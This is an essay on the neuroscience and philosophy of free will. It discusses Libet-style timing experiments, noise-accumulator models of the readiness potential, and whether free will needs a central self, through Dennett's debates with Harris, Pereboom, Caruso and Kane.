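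These results support the diagnosis, since the reported time of the urge depends on what happens after it. They don't show that the urge has no exact time, because a clock can give the wrong time for an event that happened at a definite moment. They also don't explain away the readiness potential, which began half a second before the movement regardless of where participants said the clock's spot was, so if it reflects a decision, that decision still came before the movement.

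### Does a veto need its own preparation?

Libet's idea of a conscious veto is hard to reconcile with his own conclusion that decisions to move begin unconsciously. If a conscious decision to move needs about 400 milliseconds of unconscious preparation, a conscious decision not to move should need some too. If it needs the same amount, then to cancel a movement 100 milliseconds in advance, the brain would have to begin preparing the veto 500 milliseconds before the movement, well before the person is aware of any urge to cancel. A separate conscious controller would then be no more responsible for the veto than for the movement.

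Libet replied in 1999 that a veto might need no unconscious preparation, because it controls an urge instead of producing one. This reasoning is not evidence that the veto is an exception to the pattern he had found. In 2013 Elisa Filevich, Simone Kühn and Patrick Haggard reported that brain activity before people chose whether to act or hold back differed slightly depending on what they then did.

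Libet's experimental evidence for the veto was also weak. He asked people to prepare to move at a fixed time on the clock and then hold still at the last moment. A readiness potential developed and then died away. But they knew from the start that they would not move, so they probably never cancelled a real intention.

In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and his colleagues ran a better test, in which a computer detected people's readiness potentials and turned on a stop light. People could usually cancel a movement if the light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun, which suggests that the readiness potential doesn't commit anyone to moving. The 200-millisecond limit doesn't rule out a veto after an urge that people notice only 150 milliseconds before they move, because it includes the time it takes to see and respond to the light, and somebody who changes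 her own mind doesn't have to wait for a signal.

### Grey Walter's projector

Dennett and Kinsbourne also described an experiment by the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter, whose patients had electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends commands to the muscles. The patients looked at slides and pressed a button whenever they wanted the next one. They didn't know that Grey Walter had disconnected the button and that a burst of activity in the motor cortex advanced the projector directly.

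The patients were startled because the projector seemed to anticipate their decisions, changing the slide just as they were about to press the button but before they had decided to. They then found themselves pressing it anyway, worried that the slide would change twice.

This result has an ordinary explanation, although at first it seems to confirm Libet by showing that the decision reached the projector before the patient was conscious of it. The patients were used to a delay between starting to press a button and seeing the result. Grey Walter removed the part of that delay caused by the arm's movement, so the slide changed sooner than they expected. It might have seemed early even to a patient who was conscious of her decision from the start. He could have added a delay to the projector until the effect disappeared, but that would have measured what the patients expected, not when they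 became conscious of deciding.

Grey Walter's experiment is poorly documented. Dennett and Kinsbourne relied on a talk he gave to the Osler Society in Oxford in 1963, and they cited no published report. They don't say how many patients took part, how early the slides changed or how often the effect occurred. The experiment illustrates how the timing of an action can seem wrong, but their account has too little detail to support either side.

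### A decision or a rising tide of noise

Libet assumed that the readiness potential begins when the brain starts to initiate a movement. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (2012), Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene proposed that the readiness potential's early part mostly reflects random fluctuations.

Their model is a leaky accumulator, a quantity that rises with whatever flows into it and constantly drains away. At each small step in time,

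*change in activity = (push − leak × activity) × length of step + random noise*

The push comes from the instruction to move at some point, and the person moves when the activity reaches a threshold. Suppose the push is 0.11, the leak is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. Without noise, the activity would settle at 0.11 ÷ 0.5, or 0.22, and never reach the threshold, so the exact moment of the movement depends on when noise carries the activity over it.

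Averaging can make this noise look like planning. If you filmed the sea beside a harbour wall, kept only the few seconds before each wave came over the top, and averaged the clips, the water would seem to rise smoothly towards the top of the wall, although it had been going up and down all day. Researchers do something similar when they line up brain recordings by the moment of movement and average them. Activity changes gradually, so it was usually high shortly before it crossed the threshold, and the average slopes upwards.

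Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task and chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving. The same settings also reproduced the shape of the early readiness potential, accounting for 96% of its variation over time. They then played clicks at random times and had people press the button as soon as they heard one. If activity fluctuates all the time, the quickest responses should come when it is already close to the threshold. As predicted, the voltage in the half-second before the click was more negative on trials with fast responses than on trials with slow ones. Because people could not predict the clicks, this difference could not have come from preparing for them.

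In this model, the brain commits to moving when the activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. The review *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* notes that this is close to when people report becoming aware of the decision. Schurger and colleagues' participants placed the urge 152 milliseconds before the movement on average. On this account, the long lag in Libet's results largely disappears, because he had compared the urge with the start of a fluctuation, before the brain had decided anything.

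The model includes a point at which the brain commits to moving, but this need not be the point at which the decision becomes conscious. Schurger and colleagues distinguish this commitment from the conscious decision, and leave open whether the conscious decision has any effect. They compare the commitment to tipping the first in a row of dominoes, where someone quick enough could still remove a domino near the end. *Free Will and Neuroscience*, another review, notes that the readiness potential would still have some predictive value, since it comes before both the action and the awareness.

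### How far does noise explain it?

In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had people wait for a target to appear. In some blocks people could choose to skip ahead, and in others they skipped only when told to. Their brain activity became more similar from one trial to the next before a self-chosen skip than before an instructed one. Noise alone does not predict this, and the accumulator model could reproduce it only if the noise decreased before a self-initiated action. This suggests that some consistent preparation takes place before people act.

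Other models fit the evidence too. In one, activity rises in a straight line, at a different rate each time and without moment-to-moment noise. This model can also explain the shape of the readiness potential and the waiting times. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) point out in *Probing for intentions* that neither this model nor Schurger's noisy one treats the start of the slope as a separate event that sets off the movement. So Libet's reading of the start of the slope can be wrong even if Schurger's model is also wrong.

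In two earlier experiments, researchers interrupted people and asked whether they had been preparing to move. A readiness potential was more likely to precede the answer "yes", which suggested a closer link between the potential and consciousness. Gavenas and colleagues suspected that some of these interruptions had come when it was already too late to stop the movement. They asked 24 students to press a key whenever they wanted after about three seconds, but to hold still if they heard a tone. The students then said whether they had been preparing to move when the tone sounded.

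Gavenas and colleagues analysed 20 students whose recordings showed a clear readiness potential before ordinary key presses. A build-up also appeared before the tone when students failed to stop themselves. When they held still, the activity before the tone was unrelated to whether they said they had been preparing. The apparent link returned when the researchers grouped the failures with the "yes" answers.

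Their preferred explanation is that the tone and the question lead people to consult a fluctuating process that they were not otherwise conscious of as an intention. This is very like Dennett's claim about probes. However, the students' answers were also correlated with a drop in the beta rhythm, a pattern of brain waves, over the motor cortex shortly before the tone, so something relevant was already happening before the question, even though the question may have shaped their answers.

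All these movements were also unimportant. In 2019 Uri Maoz and his colleagues compared arbitrary choices with ones that mattered. Participants chose between pairs of charities by pressing a left or right button. In some blocks their choices could determine which charity received $1,000, and in others both charities would get $500 whichever button was pressed. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before the ones that mattered.

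This is a serious problem for anyone who argues from wrist movements to decisions about jobs or marriage. Libet's main evidence for an early unconscious start was the readiness potential, which can't support a conclusion about decisions that it doesn't precede. Important decisions may still begin unconsciously, since unconscious preparation could take a form that the readiness potential doesn't reveal.

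### Wegner and the feeling of willing

The American psychologist Daniel Wegner questioned conscious control in a different way in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002). He argued that unconscious processes produce both an action and the thought of doing it. People infer that the thought caused the action because the thought comes shortly before the action and fits it, and nothing else seems to be the cause. Wegner held that the feeling of willing comes from this inference.

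In an experiment Daniel Wegner published with Thalia Wheatley in 1999, a participant and the experimenters' accomplice used the same computer mouse to move a pointer over a picture of small objects on a screen. Meanwhile, the participant heard words through headphones. On some trials the accomplice secretly made the pointer stop on a particular object, such as a swan. Participants felt more strongly that they had meant to stop there if they heard "swan" one or five seconds before the stop than if they heard it 30 seconds before or just after.

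So people can feel that they intended something another person brought about. But an inference that is sometimes wrong can still usually be right. Wet streets usually mean that it has rained, though occasionally a street-cleaning lorry has passed. Wegner accepted that the feeling of willing often matches what caused the action.

There is also better evidence that conscious plans influence action than the feeling of having willed it. In a 1997 study by Peter Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter, students had to write a report over the Christmas holidays. About 70% of those who had decided exactly when and where to write it finished on time, compared with about a third of the others. Wegner could say that the brain processes underlying the plan caused this difference. But if the plan is one of those processes, that is no reason to deny that the plan had an effect.

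Dennett thought that Wegner had important insights but expressed them in terms borrowed from the Cartesian theatre, and in 2004 he asked Wegner how he would explain them without those terms. Wegner had written that "we inhabit an extraordinarily complicated machine" and that conscious will is a useful guide to ourselves. Dennett asked who lives in the machine and who consults the guide. If it is a small conscious self, Wegner has brought back the inner observer. If it is the whole person, the unconscious processes that produce her action are part of her, so their role is not evidence that something else acted in her place.

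This is a good criticism of Wegner's language, but he could restate his main claim without that language: the brain events that make up conscious thoughts about an action do not cause it. That claim is about cause and effect, so an experiment like Gollwitzer and Brandstätter's answers it better than the argument against the theatre does.

### Predicting a choice seconds ahead

In 2008 Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and their colleagues reported a much longer gap than Libet's. Fourteen people lay in a brain scanner and pressed a button with the left or right hand whenever they felt like it. Letters on a screen changed every half-second, and people reported which letter was showing when they made up their minds. Software found patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, that predicted the choice up to seven seconds before people said they had made it. Scanners detect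 changes in blood flow, which lag behind brain activity, so the information may have been present up to ten seconds before the reported decision.

Dennett and Kinsbourne's diagnosis cannot explain a gap of seven seconds. They thought that questions about the order of experiences lose their meaning when the experiences occur within a few hundred milliseconds of each other, which is less than a tenth of that gap. Nobody would mistake a letter on the screen for one that had appeared 14 letters earlier.

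A better reply is that the predictions were about 60% accurate, when guessing would give 50%. Knowing which of two equally likely buttons someone will press takes one bit of information, and a prediction that is right 60% of the time provides about 0.03 bits, or 3% of that. If the choice had already been made and the scanner could read it clearly, the predictions would have been far better. The scans may have faintly detected a settled decision, but they are just as consistent with a slight leaning that left the choice open.

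This leaning could have an ordinary source, because people who try to choose freely between left and right tend to be influenced by what they have just done, for example by switching sides too often. In 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed that software could predict similar choices from people's previous presses alone about as well as from brain scans. The scans in Soon's experiment may therefore have partly detected the after-effects of the last choice rather than an unconscious version of the next one.

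Slow fluctuations in the brain could also influence a choice. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation of Movement* reports scans in which activity built up in sensory, association and motor areas several seconds before people moved of their own accord. The researchers interpret this as activity gradually accumulating across a network. The build-up alone doesn't reveal which hand a person will use, but it shows that activity seconds before a movement need not come from a finished decision. According to Technology Networks' *How the Brain Initiates Spontaneous Actions*, Maoz and Schurger have both challenged the view that the brain contains preconscious information about an action seconds before it begins.

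Recordings from single neurons gave more accurate predictions over a shorter period. In 2011 Itzhak Fried, Roy Mukamel and Gabriel Kreiman used electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients to predict a decision to move with more than 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the patients said they felt the urge. That accuracy is harder to dismiss as a slight leaning, and 700 milliseconds is longer than the period over which Dennett and Kinsbourne thought the timing of experience was blurred. But an accumulator model would also allow such predictions, because activity already near a threshold is likely to cross it soon. Gavenas and colleagues report that a version of the model built from simulated neurons can reproduce the activity of individual cells before a movement.

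Dennett had another reply, which doesn't depend on accuracy. In *Freedom Evolves* he argued that people feel left out of their own decisions only because they imagine themselves as something very small, waiting in one part of the brain for news from the rest. If a person includes the processes that prepare her choices, their early start means that she takes time to decide. The reply applies to a lead of seven seconds as well as one of 350 milliseconds, since it doesn't depend on when anything becomes conscious.

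It would be less reassuring if a scanner could predict a carefully considered choice before the person began to consider it, and the prediction held whatever reasons she then came across. The early processes would still be hers, but her deliberation would not affect the outcome. Soon's experiment could not test this because the participants had no reason to prefer either button, and so nothing to deliberate about.

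## Whether free will needs a central self

The experiments on timing are consistent with people's deliberations affecting what they do. Even if they do, it is still unclear who is deliberating. If a person's brain contains many processes competing for influence and no inner self in charge of them, it can seem that the processes decide and the person merely lives with the result. This worry can be stated as an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

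1. A person acts freely only if she controls what she does.
2. She controls what she does only if a single central controller inside her, her real self, directs it.
3. Nobody has a central controller of this kind.
4. So nobody acts freely.

The blogger SocraticGadfly (2005), in *Dennett's wrong stance on free will*, agreed with Dennett that the mind has no inner author, but drew a conclusion that Dennett had resisted: "If there's no Central Meaner, then, there's no Central Willer." On this view, free will is possible in principle, but human psychology rules it out.

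Academic philosophers rarely state the whole argument, but some discuss its parts. Ismael starts *On Being Someone* with the difference between a wink, which you do, and a blink, which your body does. The natural explanation is that you chose to wink. But Ismael notes that Dennett and other well-known writers on the mind say the brain contains no self, and that neuroscientists looking in the brain find no "fused locus of control". If choosing requires such a locus, your wink is no more your doing than your blink.

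Ismael, who rejects this conclusion, connects the problem with Descartes's claim that he could distinguish no parts in himself as a thinking thing. Anyone who shares Descartes's conviction will doubt that a collection of processes could be an agent. But the conviction is poor evidence that the mind has no parts, since split-brain patients report feeling unchanged after surgery.

The argument works only if "central controller" means the same thing in its second and third premises. If it means one part of the brain that is always in command, the evidence favours the third premise, but it is hard to see why freedom should require such a controller. If it means any process that brings together what a person knows and wants before she acts, the second premise is plausible, but the third is probably false, because people seem to use such a process whenever they deliberate.

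### Control without a commander

Dennett accepted the first and third premises and rejected the second, because he had a different idea of what control is. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), he distinguished control from causation by comparing ballistic trajectories with remote control. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does, but she can't control it once she has fired it. Control in this sense requires feedback, as when the pilot of a radio-controlled aircraft sees it drifting and corrects its course.

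Dennett argued in *Elbow Room* that the past doesn't control a person, even if earlier events cause everything she does, because nothing in the past can detect what she is doing now and respond to it. Similarly, NASA loses control of a spacecraft that goes out of range, even though sunlight reflected from the Earth still reaches it.

In Dennett's view, people control their degrees of freedom, an engineering term for the independent ways in which a system can vary. A door on its hinges has one, and a human arm has seven, not counting the fingers. People can also vary what they say, plan and attend to. In a conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Dan Dennett and Sean Carroll on illusions, consciousness, free will* (2020), Dennett put the total in the millions and said that "we're not in anybody's control but our own". He compared this with growing up,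 in which parents guide a small child but eventually have to let her go and trust that she can guide herself.

Dennett (2017), in *Reflections on Sam Harris’ “Free Will”*, used the card game bridge to show how control differs from merely doing something. A bridge player sometimes does better to play a low card, even when a high one would win the trick. A careless player and a mechanical doll that always plays its highest card might both put down the ace when the six would have been better. But the player could have played the six if she had noticed a reason to, whereas the doll would have played the ace regardless. The player therefore has some control over her game and the doll has none, even if earlier causes determine what both of them do.

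Feedback doesn't have to go to one place. In his coalition account, Dennett (2001) called the brain's "top" "distributed, not localized". But feedback alone isn't enough for free will. The body uses feedback to regulate its temperature by sweating, and sweating isn't a free action. Dennett also has to explain which of the things that happen in a person count as her actions.

### Making yourself small

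Dennett's remark that people imagine themselves as something very small also explains why the second premise can seem obvious. In an interview with Susan Blackmore, he described how this happens when you think about raising your arm. You naturally suppose that one part of your brain sends a signal and the arm moves, and your reasons seem to come from a store somewhere else in the brain. If you keep going, every part that does anything ends up outside you, and you shrink to a point with nothing left to control, so Dennett advised making yourself big instead.

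Dennett's main example of someone who makes himself small was Sam Harris, an American author with a doctorate in neuroscience, whose short book *Free Will* (2012) argues that free will is an illusion. Harris wrote that when he drank coffee instead of tea one morning, events in his brain had made the choice for him, and that he, "as the conscious witness" of his thoughts and actions, could not inspect or influence those events. Dennett replied that Harris had reduced himself to a spectator in the Cartesian theatre.

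Dennett also thought Harris had considered too short a period. A tennis player can't influence the brain processes that return a serve once the ball is on its way, but her years of practice have shaped them. Similarly, Harris could decide tonight to drink tea tomorrow and remind himself at breakfast. For Dennett, the agent is the whole person over months and years, and she exercises much of her control by influencing her own later choices.

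This could make the self too big. If everything in a person's brain and body is part of her, an epileptic seizure might seem to be something she does. But Dennett also asked whether the person could have responded to a reason not to act. In his example, someone who says "thank you" out of habit is unaware of the brain events that make her say it, but she would have stayed silent if she had had a reason to. A reason can't stop a seizure. Ismael similarly counts a routine activity as a person's own if her deliberation could take control of it. An act is therefore hers if it could have responded to her reasons, however much of her brain took part.

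### Someone who can answer

People can also tell each other their reasons. In *The Self as a Responding—and Responsible—Artifact* (2003), Dennett wrote that competition in the brain produces "only partially coherent agency". He argued that the illusion of a unified self evolved in creatures able to respond to requests and questions about their own decisions.

Suppose your neighbour asks why you parked across his gate. You may have done it without thinking, but you now have to find a reason, judge whether it is good enough, and perhaps move the car. Even if no central self did the parking, there is now someone who can answer for it. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett added that moral responsibility requires beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. This seems reasonable, since you could hardly answer your neighbour's complaint if you couldn't consider whether you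 had been wrong. The requirement is demanding, but it doesn't include having a central self.

People are often mistaken about why they did something. In a 2015 discussion replayed in Philosophy Talk's *Daniel Dennett Retrospective* (2024), an interviewer suggested that people make up most of their explanations afterwards, and asked whether this showed that free will is an illusion. Dennett said it showed that free will is *sometimes* an illusion. Magicians and others manipulate people's choices, but people who know the tricks can resist them.

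Velleman points out that saying something can lead people to act on it. This applies to inaccurate reasons too. If you tell your neighbour that you only stopped for a minute, you may hurry because you said so. But people would not really be answering for their actions if the reasons they gave never affected what they did.

### The car keys

A man drives to a party, knowing that after a few drinks he always thinks he is fit to drive. At seven o'clock, while he is sober, he gives his car keys to the host and asks her to keep them if he drinks. By midnight he has had five beers. He feels fine and asks for the keys. She refuses, they argue, and he goes home in a taxi.

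In Dennett's sense, the man controlled how he got home.

1. He remembered driving home drunk from an earlier party and how horrified he had been the next morning.
2. He predicted that he would want to drive at midnight and would do so if he had the keys.
3. He decided that avoiding an accident mattered more to him than convenience.
4. He gave away the keys, so that wanting to drive would not be enough to make him do it.
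5. If he had found a spare key in his jacket and driven home anyway, he could have learned from this and left the car at home next time.

Suppose a man decided early in the evening not to drive home and gave someone else his keys. By midnight, the wish to drive had become dominant in his brain. If only the dominant wish at the moment of action controlled what he did, he would have driven. His earlier decision prevailed, partly because someone else had the keys, and this didn't require anything inside him to be in charge for the whole evening.

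A defender of the second premise could say that a central controller gave away the keys at seven and that the beer then disabled it. The example is consistent with this but doesn't require it. Different parts of the brain could do the remembering, predicting and deciding, as long as each could affect the next. If the memory of the earlier party hadn't influenced what he did at the door, he would have kept his keys.

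Dennett described several tricks of this kind. People who can't resist junk food don't keep it in the house. A farmer who has dropped a quarter down an outdoor toilet throws in a five-dollar note to give himself enough reason to climb down, since he wouldn't do it for a quarter. Harris objected that someone who clears the sweets out of his house can't know why he managed it today and not yesterday. But people often do know, and the man at the party, for example, could point to that horrified morning.

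Dennett also mentioned laws that make a party's host partly responsible if a drunk guest drives away and causes damage. He argued that if people can be responsible for how they influence others, they can be responsible for how they influence themselves.

### Many partial wills

SocraticGadfly anticipated the reply that a mind with no central will might have several smaller ones. But some would be weaker or more fleeting than others, so "not all free wills are equally free". At midnight the man at the party might seem to have two wills, one to drive and one to keep his promise to himself.

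The wish to drive is not much like a will, though. Only the man can remember the earlier party, imagine an accident or agree to take a taxi, because he can weigh his different wishes against one another. As Ismael explained in the retrospective, a person who wakes up wanting to stay in bed, but also having reasons to get up, can consider both. On her reading of Dennett, the act is the person's own whether they stay in bed or get up.

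Dennett accepted that people are freer at some times than at others. When a student asked whether people might have free will in some things and not in others, Dennett thought this was obviously possible, because gluttony, obsession and strong emotion can overcome people.

The objection is stronger when parts of a mind can't combine their information, as with the split-brain patient T.J. If her right hand did something, and the processes guiding her left hand had information that counted against doing it, there might be no simple answer to whether *she* did it freely. But this shows that free will depends on the parts of a mind being connected, which is a much weaker requirement than a central controller.

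### Can an abstraction deserve anything?

Dennett defined the self as a centre of narrative gravity, which is an abstraction, and an abstraction can't act or deserve punishment. If the self is the agent, his theory seems to leave nobody to hold responsible.

Dennett's comparison of selves with dollars suggests a reply, since he thought of moral responsibility in a similar way. According to the description of a talk in CMU Humanists' *Carl Sagan Fest, featuring Daniel Dennett* (2018), responsibility is a status that cultures create and maintain, like ownership or money, and it is just as real as if they hadn't created it. A debt, for example, is not a physical object, but a man who owes 10,000 dollars may have to sell his car to pay it.

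The comparison explains how responsibility can be real, but not how the main character of a story could be responsible for anything. Even with the debt, the man himself has to find the money. A better answer uses Menary's view that the self is the whole human being, since people praise or punish human beings. Dennett came close to saying this in 2015, when a student asked whether there could be a self without free will. He replied that the self "is what does those actions". This differs from his own definition of "self", but a theory of responsibility needs this sense of the word.

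### Has Dennett changed the subject?

In *The Marionette's Lament*, Harris (2014) accepted much of Dennett's account of how people plan, learn and influence themselves, but objected that this is not what people mean by free will. People feel that they are the conscious source of their thoughts and actions. Harris thought that if causes they can't see or feel produce everything they do, it doesn't help to tell them that these causes are "also me".

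Harris compared Dennett with someone who tells believers in Atlantis that it is real and is in fact Sicily, even though no advanced civilisation vanished underwater there. Dennett preferred to compare free will with the sun. When people learned that the sun did not go round the Earth, they still believed in the sun. Harris answered that thoughts, efforts and choices are like the sun, whereas free will is like the belief that the sun goes round the Earth.

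What people believe partly determines which comparison fits better. Dennett cited a 2005 study by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues, who asked people to imagine a supercomputer that could use earlier events and the laws of nature to predict everything that will happen. It predicts that a man called Jeremy will rob a bank, and he does. About three-quarters of participants said Jeremy had acted of his own free will. Harris doubted that they had understood what determinism implies.

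Later research suggests that people have no settled view on whether determinism rules out moral responsibility. In 2007 Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described to participants a universe in which earlier events completely determine every decision. When they asked in the abstract whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86% of participants said no. But when they described a man in that universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and children, 72% said he was fully responsible.

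The idea of a small inner self matters more to Harris's objection than these surveys do. He says people feel identical to one channel of information in their conscious minds. But he thinks this ordinary sense of self is an illusion, so he and Dennett agree that nobody has the freedom such a self was supposed to have. Dennett corrects the idea of the self first and then asks what freedom a whole person can have. This changes the subject in one respect, but Harris doesn't show that the freedom people care about disappears with the illusion.

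The biologist Jerry Coyne, who writes Why Evolution Is True, made a similar objection to Dennett's idea of self-control. In Coyne's view, genes and environment determine whether a person's brain makes them behave as society expects. Dennett could agree about the causes and still say that the man who gave away his keys controlled himself better than one who kept them. They disagree more seriously about whether anyone deserves blame.

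### Nobody chooses where to start

The British philosopher Galen Strawson has a well-known argument that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

1. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on what she is like, including her character, beliefs and desires.
2. To be ultimately responsible for the act, she must be ultimately responsible for being like that.
3. She could be responsible for it only if she had chosen to be like that, and her choice would have depended on what she was like before.
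4. The same goes for her earlier character, and so on back to a childhood character that she didn't choose.
5. So she is not ultimately responsible for anything she does.

Whether people choose the inclinations they start with doesn't depend on whether the brain has a centre. Even a soul in complete command of the pineal gland would have started with inclinations it had not chosen. Gregg Caruso, an American philosopher who debated Dennett in their book *Just Deserts* (2021), also argues that what people are like and what they do ultimately come from factors beyond their control. He concludes that nobody deserves praise or blame in the sense that matters most in this debate, and his position would be the same if the brain had a central controller.

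Dennett agreed that nobody is the ultimate source of their own character, but thought it didn't matter. Someone lucky enough to grow up with normal abilities can take partial credit for looking after them and improving them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks responsibility must be either total or nonexistent.

Bruce Waller doubted that being a competent adult by Dennett's standards is enough to make blame fair. Lemos (2017) retells his example in *A Libertarian Response to Dennett and Harris on Free Will*. Ann and Barbara, both competent by those standards, have each promised to help a friend move house, but each would rather go to the beach. Ann thinks briefly and goes to the beach, while Barbara thinks for longer and keeps her promise. If determinism is true, causes that neither woman ultimately controlled explain why Barbara thought for longer. Waller argued that it is therefore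 unfair to blame Ann.

Dennett replied that civilised society depends on holding all competent adults to the same rules, and that anyone who wants its benefits has to accept those rules. Waller pointed out that the only other option is to live as a hermit, so people hardly have a choice. He is right that this kind of consent doesn't make the rules fair. The rules may still be fairer than any alternative, and Dennett complained that Waller hadn't described a workable one.

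In *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, Pereboom (2017) agrees with Dennett that people can shape and control their actions even if determinism is true. Their dispute is over *basic desert*, which means deserving blame just because one knowingly did wrong, whatever good the blame might do. Pereboom denies that people have the control this requires. He points out that if a theory can count as compatibilist without allowing for basic desert, nearly everyone in the debate is a compatibilist, including himself.

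In Pereboom's best-known argument, neuroscientists press a button that makes a man called Plum reason more selfishly, and as a result he decides to kill White. Plum is often selfish anyway, he still responds to reasons, and no irresistible urge drives him. He therefore meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility, but many people think he doesn't deserve blame. Pereboom then asks how ordinary causes beyond Plum's control would make him any more deserving of blame.

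Dennett thought other agents threaten our freedom in a way the rest of the world does not, because they can read our minds and adapt to what we do. Sunlight reflected from a ripe apple may cause you to pick it, but it isn't trying to control you. This difference is real but doesn't fully answer Pereboom. If lightning had set off the neuroscientists' machine, no agent would have manipulated Plum, yet it would still seem odd to blame him more. Giving Plum a central controller wouldn't help him either, since the machine could act on the controller.

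Dennett defends punishment by comparing it to the red and yellow cards in football. Referees don't excuse a dirty player because of his upbringing, and without penalties the game would not be worth playing. Pereboom answers that a punishment justified only by its good effects is an incentive, and that nobody deserves an incentive. He would treat dangerous criminals somewhat as we treat people with infectious diseases, by detaining them if necessary and trying to help them recover. Dennett gives good reasons for holding people responsible, but he doesn't establish that they deserve punishment in Pereboom's sense.

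### Libertarians with and without a centre

Libertarians about free will believe that people have it and that determinism is therefore false. The name is unrelated to the political view. Some, including the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, hold that a free act begins with the agent herself and not with any earlier event, which philosophers call agent causation. These libertarians can accept the second premise of the argument against free will, because they believe in a single source of free action, but they reject the third.

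Brain research can't easily refute theories of agent causation, since the agent in these theories isn't a region that a scanner could find. But this makes it hard to explain what the agent contributes. According to Dennett, Chisholm admitted that each free choice would be "a little miracle". Agent causation also doesn't settle whether T.J. is one agent or two.

Brincker (2015), in *Evolution Beyond Determinism*, explains that Dennett distrusted any theory in which explanation stops at the agent. He thought that many people resist determinism because they assume a whole can't be freer than its parts. In *Freedom Evolves* he called this assumption an illusion, and argued that over a very long time evolution had built free creatures out of parts that were not free. For example, a bridge player can respond to a reason for playing the six, even though no neuron in her brain can.

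Robert Kane developed a libertarian theory that doesn't need agent causation. Lemos defends it with Kane's example of a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting. Kane suggests that her efforts to make each choice take place in separate networks in her brain, and that the conflict between them could magnify tiny random events enough to leave the outcome undetermined. Whichever she chooses, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do, so Kane holds her responsible for it. Over time, choices like this form her character and make her responsible for later acts that her character determines.

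Dennett objected that it shouldn't matter where the randomness comes from. If the random part of the woman's brain died, surgeons could replace it with a radio link to a lump of radium in a laboratory, and few people would feel freer with such a link. Lemos accepts the radio link, as long as the device responds to her efforts and reasons as her brain did. This condition keeps the decision connected to her, but it doesn't explain how the randomness gives her more control than she would have without it.

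Whatever its merits, Kane's theory doesn't depend on a central controller. In his theory, undetermined choices come from competition between networks, and Dennett also looked to such competition to explain decisions.

### Free will rescued, experience denied?

Dennett said that free will is real but isn't what most people think it is. He was much less willing to accept the private, indescribable qualities that many philosophers attribute to experience. In Philosophy Talk's retrospective, Josh Landy, who felt sure that the taste of his Earl Grey tea was real, asked why Dennett hadn't defended the reality of experience in the same way. His co-host, Ray Briggs, suggested that Dennett had followed the science and reached different conclusions on the two subjects.

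The two cases differ less than Landy's question suggests, because in both Dennett accepted what a brain could do and rejected something extra. He accepted that people choose, plan and answer for what they do, but denied that they have a power to escape causation. He also accepted that people enjoy tea and can tell it from coffee, but denied that its taste has a private quality beyond these reactions.

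Dennett was consistent in how he treated free will and experience, but his reinterpretation is easier to accept for free will. We want free will mainly so that we can do things like make plans, keep promises and hold one another responsible. If self-control makes these possible, it gives us most of what we wanted from free will. Landy, however, doesn't want the taste of his tea only for what it enables him to do. Someone can also accept Dennett's account of control and still believe that tasting tea involves more than reacting to it.

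### Which theories need a centre?

In a 2009 survey that Dennett cites, just over 59% of philosophers were compatibilists, 13% were libertarians and 12% denied that anyone has free will. A 2020 repeat found almost the same share of compatibilists. The survey had no question about a central self, but most of the theories of free will discussed here don't need a central controller in the brain.

| Theory | What free will requires | Effect of losing a central controller |
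|---|---|---|
| An inner commander, as in Descartes | One self that gives the orders from one place | Fatal, unless the self can act on the brain in many places |
| Free will as Harris thinks people feel it | A conscious inner source of every thought and act | Fatal, though Harris rejects this freedom for other reasons too |
| Agent causation | An agent who starts actions without any earlier event causing her to | Not fatal if the agent isn't part of the brain, but it becomes harder to say how she acts on it |
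| Kane's libertarianism | Some undetermined choices between things the person is trying to do | None |
| Dennett's compatibilism | Self-control, and the ability to respond to reasons and answer for one's acts | None, as long as the person can bring together what she knows and wants |
| The scepticism of Strawson, Caruso and Pereboom | Ultimate responsibility or basic desert, which nobody has | None, because the case against free will is the same either way |

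Brains could fail to meet the condition in Dennett's row. If what people knew and valued almost never affected what they did, because each habit or urge operated separately, they would have little of the self-control he described. For example, the man at the party would remember the earlier drive home with horror and still put the keys in his pocket.
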